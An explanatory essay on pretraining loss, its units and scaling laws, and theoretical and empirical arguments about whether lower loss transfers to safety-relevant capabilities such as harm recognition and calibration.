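# Generative pretraining and safety-relevant capabilities: why lower loss may transfer, and the evidence

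## What pretraining loss measures and which capabilities matter for safety

Generative pretraining trains a neural network to predict data from the data that comes before it. It is the first stage in building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. At every point in a huge body of text, the network assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts the network to give the actual continuation a higher probability. Developers track progress with a number called the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the network predicts text it has not trained on, so a lower loss is better.

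Developers try to lower pretraining loss mainly because they expect the model to get better at other tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. Some of the abilities they expect to improve matter for safety, including identifying harmful requests and answers that are probably wrong. Whether a lower loss improves these abilities is a separate question from whether a model acts on them, though the two are easily confused.

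### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) explains step by step. The algorithm starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text (a plain English letter takes one). It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

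*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 to 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3. The tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss needed about 1.3 tokens per English word. In an example from Liu and colleagues, byte-pair encoding splits the 40-byte sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." into 13 tokens, or 3.1 bytes per token. Their standard tokenizer, with a 200,000-token vocabulary, averaged 4.45 bytes per token over a large body of text.

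At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and a passage of five tokens yields four predictions. The loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.01 costs 4.61. Averaging over *n* predictions gives

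$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position *i*, $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and *q* is the model's probability. This average is the cross-entropy of the model's predictions. The pretraining loss is the cross-entropy on held-out data, meaning text that resembles the training text but played no part in training. If a model sees each passage only once, every new batch is as good as held-out when it arrives, which is why Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, could use a smoothed training loss as an estimate of the held-out one.

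An average like this covers very uneven material. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models that predict text byte by byte and looked at where the loss fell. Many bytes cost almost nothing, and the large losses clustered near the boundaries between chunks of text. (The last letters of a long word are nearly free once the rest is there; the first letter is not.)

### One loss in four units

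Natural logarithms give a loss in nats. Papers also report perplexity, bits per token and bits per byte, all of which express the same quantity. Here is a loss of 2.0 nats per token in each of them, for text that averages 4.5 bytes per token:

| Unit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | | 2.0 |
| Perplexity | $e^{2.0}$ | 7.39 |
| Bits per token | 2.0 ÷ ln 2 | 2.89 |
| Bits per byte | 2.89 ÷ 4.5 | 0.64 |

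A perplexity of 7.39 means that the model does as well, on average, as one that always spreads its probability evenly over 7.39 tokens, including the right one. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes bits per byte as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model's predictions needs for each byte of text. An uncompressed byte has eight bits, so 0.64 bits per byte means compressing the text to about 8% of its original size, not counting the space the model takes up.

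Loss is measured per byte because losses per token are not comparable between tokenizers. A tokenizer with longer tokens makes each prediction harder but requires fewer predictions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained models on Polish text from before 1918, reports 2.6726 nats per token for its 349-million-parameter model. At that corpus's 3.356 bytes per token, this is 1.149 bits per byte. At 4.5 bytes per token, the same loss per token would be only 0.86 bits per byte.

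Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* using untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so its loss per token is about the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A bigger vocabulary raises that loss and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models had the lowest bits per byte at a vocabulary size of about 24,000. Between two released tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, 200,000, the untrained result differed by 0.88 bits per byte, more than the whole loss in the table above. This does not show that trained models differ by as much, and bits per byte is still a sound measure of compression. But comparisons are safest between models that share a tokenizer.

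### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after the words "She ordered a cup of", half of all texts continue with "tea" and half with "coffee". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 nats at that position. This is the entropy of the text at that point, and no model can have a lower average loss. A model that gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.916 nats. The additional 0.223 nats is excess loss, which comes from the model's mistaken probabilities.

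The same split holds in general. Writing *p* for the true distribution and *q* for the model's,

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The left side is the cross-entropy. The right side is the sum of the entropy, which depends only on the data, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere. Prediction improves only when this divergence falls.

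Splitting a measured loss is harder than splitting the formula, because nobody knows the true distribution of text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, estimated the entropy as the level the loss approached as models grew. This assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. The method worked for images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, where billion-parameter models came within a few nats per image of the estimated entropy. For language, even the largest models of 2020 gave no usable estimate.

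The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the entropy of the next token falls as the context gets longer. The decline roughly follows a power law in both a set of machine-written short stories and a set of Wikipedia articles, and is steeper for the stories. Tokenization matters less here because, as Wang and colleagues note, a reversible tokenizer leaves the total entropy of a text unchanged and only spreads it over more or fewer tokens.

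### How the loss falls with scale

Developers lower the loss mainly by training larger models on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and fitted a formula to their final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which remains however well the model is trained. The term with *D* is the extra loss from limited training on a limited sample. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this term to context, because a model trained on more text can learn dependencies between tokens that are farther apart. The formula is often called Chinchilla, after the model that the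 team built from its findings, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The original constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a published plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit keeps the same formula, with the floor *E* = 1.8172, exponents α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, *A* = 482.01 and *B* = 2085.43.

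Putting in Chinchilla's size and data gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats per token. On this estimate, excess loss, the part that a model can still improve, is only 8% of the total. Doubling both the parameters and the data would lower the total by less than 2%, to 1.94, but would remove more than a fifth of the excess.

The size of that part is uncertain, though, and so is any estimate of how close a model is to perfect prediction. The original constants put Chinchilla's loss at 1.92 and the floor at 1.69, an excess of 0.23 nats, while the corrected fit gives an excess of 0.16 nats.

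As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. If developers split a compute budget between parameters and data in the best proportion, the excess loss falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α+β) (restated in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). With the corrected constants the exponent is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes roughly a third of the excess. The formula describes well-tuned runs. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings for each small model, but they got an accurate one with 256.

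The exact form of the scaling law is not settled either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining parameters and data. On one selection of training runs, its formula reached an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) of 0.995, against 0.954 for the Chinchilla form, but on the full set of those runs the gap was tiny.

Researchers can apply the same procedure to images, molecules and genomes by writing them as sequences of symbols. Henighan and colleagues found similar scaling curves for images, video and mathematical problems.

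### From base model to assistant

Pretraining uses the bulk of the data, mostly general web text. The later stages use less of it and choose it more carefully.

Midtraining comes next. The term is recent and loosely defined, and according to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of midtraining as a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining but more than post-training, and that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics into the general text. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, as dropping to nearly zero during this phase. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) says midtraining is also used to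 extend the length of text that the model can handle. The objective usually remains next-token prediction.

A model that has gone through only these stages is a base model, which continues a document when given its start. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent using example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outcomes. Pretraining loss describes the base model, but the systems people use have also been post-trained, which complicates any inference from the loss to their behaviour.

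### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts or trains it to, while a disposition is what it tends to do by default in a given situation. Many researchers call a disposition a "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Capabilities and dispositions call for different measurements. One good answer can show that a capability exists, but a failure proves little, since a different prompt might have produced a success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this point by separating competence, having a capability, from performance, displaying it successfully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. To measure a disposition, evaluators need to report how often a behavior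 occurs and under what test conditions. More of a disposition is also not always better. Each item in the propensity battery has a lower and an upper bound for the suitable response, so a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless.

Dispositions can also affect ordinary test scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four dispositions, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these dispositions led to predictable differences in task performance.

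Safety-relevant capabilities can be sorted by their likely effect. Protective capabilities help make a system safe, such as recognising that a request or plan would cause harm, or calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Hazardous capabilities increase the damage that a system or its user could do, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, or skill at breaking into computer systems. Some capabilities are both. Knowing which laboratory procedures are dangerous helps a model screen requests, but also helps a person who wants to carry the procedures out. Having either kind of capability doesn't determine what a model will do, so a model that recognises a request as harmful may still help with it.

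### The chain from compute to safer behaviour

The argument that better pretraining makes AI systems safer needs four claims:

1. More compute lowers pretraining loss.
2. Lower loss improves performance on downstream tasks, that is, tasks other than the prediction task itself. This improvement goes by the name of transfer.
3. The improved tasks include those that draw on protective capabilities.
4. Stronger protective capabilities make a model's behaviour safer.

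Each claim could fail while the others hold. A developer could waste compute on a badly tuned run and get a poor loss. A model could get better at predicting boilerplate or the spelling of names without getting better at any useful task, so researchers measure task scores as well as loss. Coding could improve while calibration did not. And a model could become excellent at recognising harm and still cause it, because behaviour also depends on dispositions. These include the model's alignment prior, which is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when told to play a character such as an AI assistant.

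The chain leaves out hazardous capabilities, which the same fall in loss may also increase. All four claims could then be true of a model that behaves better by default but does far more damage when it or its user behaves badly.

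## Why better text prediction should require broader abilities

The main reason to expect that a lower loss will improve other tasks is an informal argument. (Theorems back parts of it, under further assumptions.) Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI announced its GPT-3 model. It has four steps:

1. People produce text, and what they write depends on what they know, how they reason and what they want.
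2. A model can therefore predict text perfectly only if something inside it does the work of that knowledge, reasoning and wanting.
3. Training picks up cheap regularities such as spelling and grammar first, because they help almost everywhere.
4. After that, most of what a model can still gain lies in facts, reasoning and the modelling of authors, so further progress in prediction has to come from there.

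The first two steps are hard to dispute. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so at some point learning to add is more efficient than memorising sums.

For the third step, Branwen gives rough figures for what a model has learned at each level of loss, here in bits per character:

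| Loss | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words turn up near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Sentences that make sense, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |

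A model's gains in prediction are large early in training and tiny later. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no grasp of gender would guess evenly between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Calling somebody dead ten sentences after calling them alive adds far less still. Branwen concludes that the last bits are the deepest, because predicting them requires the causal reasoning, common sense and understanding of other minds that a model still lacks.

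The fourth step is the weak one because the argument does not establish how much of the remaining loss comes from predicting boilerplate and the spelling of names.

### Predicting and compressing are the same task

In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly argued that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that produced it. His fuller account treats prediction as compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which compares compression with benchmark scores, traces the equivalence between prediction and compression to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951.

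*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how to turn a predictor into a compressor with arithmetic coding. The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. The slice for the actual next token becomes the new interval, and the sender repeats the division for each token until the end of the text. The sender then transmits one number from the final interval, and the receiver recovers the text by running the model and retracing the divisions.

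Good predictions keep the interval wide, and a number in a wide interval takes fewer binary digits to specify. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 leave an interval 1/16 wide, which takes about 4 bits to specify. Their losses are 1, 2 and 1 bits, which also add up to 4. The total loss on a text therefore equals the length of its compressed file, to within a bit or two.

A compressor can also be turned into a text predictor. If adding a word to a text makes the compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that word a probability of 1/8. Even gzip, a common compression program, can be used to generate text this way.

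In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever used compression to explain transfer. Let *X* be a mass of ordinary text, *Y* the data of some task, and *C* the length of a compressed file. A good enough compressor satisfies

$$C(X \text{ and } Y \text{ together}) \;\le\; C(X) + C(Y)$$

because it can use patterns in *X* to shorten *Y*. The saving measures the structure that the two have in common, and a better compressor finds more of it. The ideal compressor, which would find the shortest program that outputs the data, is impossible to compute. Sutskever regards the training of a large neural network as a small-scale search for such a program.

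This explains how text prediction could help with a task that nobody had in mind during training, but it doesn't show that the help will be large. Sutskever acknowledges that *X* may be useless for *Y*, in which case even the best compressor can't use *X* to compress *Y* further, and that the theory still relies on a good deal of loose reasoning. He offers one test outside language, a 2020 OpenAI project that trained networks to predict the next pixel of an image. A simple classifier could identify the pictures more accurately from the internal activations of networks that predicted pixels better.

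Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. But small networks that the team trained only on Wikipedia made both the photographs and the speech larger. These networks differed from Chinchilla in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two produced Chinchilla's general ability.

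The same experiments cast doubt on Branwen's threshold for understanding. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asks how anyone could deny that a model below that level truly understands. Delétang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, or 0.71 bits per byte. That is nearly the human figure, yet few people would say Llama 2 understands everything. The comparison is loose, since the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive markup and Llama 2 may have trained on much of its text, but a threshold that depends so much on the choice of text can't serve as a test of understanding.

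### A large gain in ability can hide in a small change of loss

Suppose one token in 1,000, such as the culprit's name after a page of clues, depends on a hard inference. A better model raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. The average loss over all 1,000 tokens falls by 0.003 bits.

If a model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token from 10% to 90%, but only on one token in a thousand, its average loss falls by 0.0022 nats per token. That is about a tenth of a percent of the 1.97 nats that the corrected fit of the Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters and data would lower its loss by about 0.034 nats, which is enough for fifteen improvements of this size. But the reduction could also come entirely from other improvements, because the average loss alone doesn't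 show which tokens improved.

Small gains also compound over long outputs. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of a task with 1,000 steps that must all be right. Raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the task's success rate from 36.8% to 90%. If each step is one token, this improvement lowers the loss by only 0.0013 bits per token. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected later, and both assumptions are often false in real work.

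### Loss as a sum over many skills

Michaud and colleagues turned the idea of skills hidden in an average into a theory of scaling. Their quantization hypothesis holds that prediction breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls on them follows a power law. If text needs the *k*-th most common quantum with probability $p_k$, a model that has learned the first *n* has a loss of

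$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha} \qquad \text{where } p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The excess loss is the combined frequency of the quanta the model hasn't learned yet. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number learned, *n*, grows in proportion to model size, and the loss falls as a power of size, as it does in practice. The loss falls more slowly with data. If learning a quantum requires some minimum number of examples, each new quantum takes more text to learn because it is rarer than the last, so the exponent for data is α/(α+1), compared with α for model size.

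A toy problem built to fit these assumptions had 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss over all of them fell smoothly, so a smooth scaling curve can hide hundreds of sudden jumps in ability.

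The pattern is less clear in real language models. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, a few tokens became predictable abruptly at a certain size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these more gradual tokens draws on several quanta. That may be true, but it means the hypothesis can fit gradual improvement as easily as sudden improvement, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameter changes in the smallest Pythia model would improve their prediction. Some groups looked like real skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with a predicted −1.08.

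The amount of skill that a given fall in loss represents depends heavily on α. If α is 0.083, as the team measured for Pythia, a model would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its excess loss. If α is 0.35, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, which allows for a minimum loss, it would need about seven times as many. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

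*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the observation that a piece of text usually draws on several skills at once. With 1,000 skills there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, too many for the training text to illustrate them all. The paper assumes that texts combine skills at random and that loss follows the usual scaling law. Under these assumptions, a model scaled up tenfold is as good at combining 2k skills as the smaller model was at combining k, and a large model must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

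A newer theory by Cagnetta and colleagues predicts how fast loss should fall with data, without invoking skills or fitting anything to the loss curves. It combines their estimates, described above, of how quickly entropy falls with context and their measurements of how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. A model can exploit a correlation only if it has seen enough text to tell it apart from chance, so more data lets it use tokens from farther back. The predicted exponents were 0.185 for machine-written children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and both matched the results from models the team trained.

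This supports the order in the table above, in which models learn nearby patterns before distant ones. But the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, which is enough for syntax but too short for most reasoning. A theory can also predict the loss curve correctly without predicting which abilities improve as loss falls.

### Rare skills, shortcuts and planning

The one-in-1,000 example also counts against the argument, because training only weakly favors a large gain in ability if that gain barely lowers the loss. A skill that matters for one token in a million would lower the loss by 0.000003 bits per token, and the model would first learn any pattern that lowers it more for the same effort, however trivial. In the quanta model, frequency alone determines the order in which skills are learned, regardless of their importance to people. Training on the same text again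 may not help, either. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds its scaling law on the quanta model, assumes that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills.

Branwen raised much the same doubts. Models might need more text than exists to learn to reason, or they might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen responded by pointing to GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. This is good evidence against the view that the approach would never work, but it doesn't help predict which abilities arrive at which loss. Branwen knew of nobody who had made such predictions for GPT-3.

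A model may also predict text well by using shortcuts, without learning the broader ability. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is the better strategy at first. Branwen argues that a large and varied body of text contains too many sums to store, so the network eventually learns the general method. This argument works for arithmetic, where the cases are endless, but it is less convincing for abilities that text seldom requires, because a shortcut may fail too rarely to raise the loss noticeably.

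Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task on which models learn a shortcut. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms running out from a centre, and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first move is hard, because it requires looking ahead to find which arm leads to the endpoint. During training, the model always gets the correct path so far, so it can find every later node by looking up what the previous one connects to. The models learned this lookup but never learned to choose the arm. With five arms, they picked the right one about a fifth of the time.

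The missing ability still shows up in the loss, since a model that guesses among five arms has a loss of 1.61 nats at the first move, while one that looks ahead has a loss of zero. The result instead contradicts the assumption that training will find any ability that would lower the loss. The order of the text also matters. The same models learned the task when the path ran backwards from the goal, which makes every step a lookup. Written reasoning can break up a hard step in a similar way. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were poor at multi-step reasoning in their heads but quite good at it when they could think out loud.

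Sutskever sounded less confident in another interview with Patel in November 2025. He suggested that models don't generalise well enough, and that this may help explain why they do better on evaluations than in real use.

### Knowing what people value

The argument implies that predicting people's words well requires modeling what they want. Sutskever said in the 2023 interview that people act on thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model could work all of these out from next-token prediction. In Branwen's example, a dozen dinner guests scheme for power as they talk, and predicting the next line requires tracking who wants what and who is deceiving whom. Predicting ordinary text, such as apologies, complaints, court judgments and advice columns, often requires similar inferences. Common moral judgments should therefore be easier to learn than distinctions people rarely write about.

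But the argument supports only the claim that a model will learn about human values, and a model can know about them without acting on them. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the author's next word, regardless of the author's motives, so a perfect predictor would continue a cruel text cruelly as often as people do. Predicting a fraudulent email well takes some understanding of what frightens its recipient, and training rewards that understanding just as it rewards understanding of kindness.

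Sutskever also suggested to Patel that a good enough model could work out how a very insightful and wise person would behave, even if no such person exists. Someone would still have to prompt the model to predict that person's behavior, and the same model could just as well predict how an unusually gifted criminal would behave.

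## What can be proved about low loss and task accuracy

Theorists have proved that a low enough loss guarantees good performance on certain tasks. Most of these guarantees cover simple classification, and several apply only when excess loss is far below that of real models. The guarantees are weakest for rare situations, including many that matter most for safety.

### Turning a task into next-word prediction

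*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) starts with the task of deciding whether a film review is positive. A language model could do this by comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" after the review, but most of the probability goes to words like "The" that begin another sentence. Adding "This movie is" after the review makes words such as "good" and "boring" far more likely, and comparing their probabilities then shows whether the review is positive.

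The general method gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, positive for words like "good" and negative for words like "boring". The score is the sum of each word's probability times its weight, and the sign of the score is the answer. The paper calls a task *natural* if a rule of this kind solves it using the true next-word probabilities. It makes this precise with two numbers, the largest weight the rule may use (*B*) and the average loss of the best such rule on the task (τ). This loss can be the hinge loss, which is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows with the shortfall. A rule that always gives a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1.

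Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on a small GPT-2 model with sentences from film reviews. A rule that used the model's probabilities for at most 30 words classified 82.6% of the sentences correctly, and 85.4% when a prompt followed each sentence. Retraining the whole model for the task gave 91.4% accuracy without a prompt.

### Where the square root comes from

Excess loss is a KL divergence, while the rule's score depends on differences between probabilities. The proof connects the two with Pinsker's inequality, which uses the KL divergence between two distributions to bound their total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of words.

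$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the limit is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. If the true probability that a word of praise comes next is 0.7, the model's probability must be between 0.6 and 0.8.

The "tea" and "coffee" example shows why there is a square root. When both words have a true probability of 0.5, a model that gives "tea" 0.6 is off by 0.1 and has an excess loss of 0.020 nats. A model that gives "tea" 0.55 is off by half as much but has only a quarter of the excess loss, 0.005 nats. Near the true distribution, excess loss grows with the square of the error, so the error grows with the square root of the excess loss.

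The rest of the proof is short. Replacing the true probabilities with the model's changes a score by at most 2*B* times the total variation distance, because any probability missing from some words turns up on others. The task loss changes no faster than the score. If the task's texts follow the same distribution as the pretraining data, a model with excess loss ε therefore satisfies

$$\text{task loss} \;\le\; \tau + B\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

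For *B* = 1 and ε = 0.02, the model's imperfect predictions add at most 0.2 to the task loss. Halving that figure requires a quarter of the excess loss, which would take more than 2,000 times the compute under the corrected Chinchilla formula. (The actual task loss may fall much faster than its upper limit.)

*B* matters as much as the excess loss. If evaluative words together have only a tenth of the probability, the rule needs weights of about 10 to reach a score of 1. The added term is then 2.0, which is larger than the loss from ignoring the text. Prompts such as "This movie is" help in both theory and practice because they shift probability to the words the rule uses, which allows smaller weights.

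In practice, people usually train a classifier on a model's features, the hundreds or thousands of numbers from which its last layer computes the probabilities. A second theorem gives the same bound for features made by averaging the model's word vectors, weighted by its predictions. In this bound, ε is relative to the best model with those word vectors. Extending the result to the ordinary features requires a further assumption, which implies that the two sets of features are linearly related. In GPT-2, the best linear fit between them left 18% to 39% unexplained, depending on the texts. The ordinary features also classified the review sentences more accurately than the averaged ones (87.5% against 83.3%), so the theory doesn't fully account for their success.

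Real models meet the assumptions only in part. The assumed excess loss of 0.02 nats is an eighth of the 0.16 estimated above for Chinchilla. Sentiment and news topics behave like natural tasks, but a task is natural only if the people who write such texts tend to reveal the answer. τ can be large even for a perfect predictor if writers are often mistaken or conceal the answer, as a fraudster would. The theorem also guarantees only that a good rule exists, and its weights still have to be found.

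### Rare contexts

The bound so far assumes that the task's texts are as common in pretraining as they are in the task. Suppose instead that they make up a fraction *a* of the pretraining data. The overall excess loss is then a weighted average:

$$\varepsilon = a\,\varepsilon_{\text{task}} + (1-a)\,\varepsilon_{\text{rest}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon_{\text{task}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{a}$$

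The second part follows because neither excess loss can be negative. In the worst case, the model predicts everything else perfectly and makes all its errors on the task. For an overall excess loss of 0.02 nats, the limits are:

| Share of pretraining data | Limit on the task's own excess loss | Limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.02 nats | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 nats | 0.32 |
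| 1 in 100 | 2 nats | 1 (no information) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 nats | None below 1 |

No two distributions can be more than 1 apart, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit at 2 nats or more. The 20 nats in the last row would allow a model to do worse than guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8 nats. The overall excess loss would have to fall to 0.00002 nats to bring the limit for such contexts back down to 0.1. This would take about 10²² times Chinchilla's compute, if the corrected Chinchilla formula held that far.

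Rare, high-stakes situations are of this kind. Little of the web describes an engineer deciding whether to override a safety alarm, or an assistant realising halfway through a job that it is helping with a crime. If a situation has no precedent in the data, *a* is zero and there is no bound.

Models may be far from the worst case. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version of their bound that depends on how a model's errors are distributed. If the errors are random and unrelated to the context, the penalty for rarity almost disappears. Rare situations also share vocabulary, facts and motives with common ones. But the quantization hypothesis described above predicts that models learn rarely used skills last, which would concentrate errors in rare contexts. The average loss doesn't show whether this happens. Evaluators can measure the loss on a collection of rare texts directly, but only for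 situations they have thought of in advance.

Improbable continuations of common contexts raise a similar problem. Wu, Lee and Ge (2023), in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, prove that a model can badly misjudge an unlikely word's probability while barely increasing its loss. By their formula, cutting the probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion adds at most 0.00023 nats. They consider it unnatural for a classification task to depend on such a difference, and exclude tasks that do. The exclusion is reasonable for film reviews, but the difference can matter for safety. Over a million runs, a harmful output would occur about ten times if its probability were one in 100,000, and almost certainly never if it were one in ten billion.

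### Equal predictions from different features

Even two models with identical predictions can differ inside. A language model's last layer gives each token a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_j$ into probabilities:

$$q(j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Subtracting 10 from each logit gives −8, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. But a detector that responds when the first logit is above 1 would work on the original model and fail on the shifted one.

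Wu and colleagues prove that for any detector that combines logits above set thresholds, there is a model with the same predictions, and so the same loss, on which the detector always outputs zero. Adding a constant to all of a text's logits can change the detector's output without changing the model's predictions. If the constant were the same for every text, adjusting the thresholds would correct for it. A constant that varies between texts is harder to correct for, since a detector tuned on some examples may fail on new ones. Rules that use probabilities, like those in the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues, don't have this problem.

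A constant shift in the logits can be cancelled by subtracting the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, leaving out the few most likely words. This works because adding a constant to every logit raises that quantity by the same constant. Wu and colleagues tested several GPT-2 and OPT models (OPT is a family from Meta) on about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They found that a single fixed vector, which they call an anchor vector, closely estimates the quantity from the features. A simple classifier can therefore correct for the shift itself.

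If an anchor vector exists, low loss does transfer to the classifier:

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{288\,\varepsilon}{\mu\,p_b^{2}\,\Gamma^{2}}$$

μ measures the overlap between pretraining and task texts and, like *a*, penalises rarity. $p_b$ is the minimum combined probability of the less likely words, and Γ is the margin by which the ideal classifier separates the two classes. There is no square root because the proof counts mistakes. With a clear margin, a model can misclassify a text only if its predictions there are wrong by some minimum amount, so a small total excess loss is possible only if there are few such texts.

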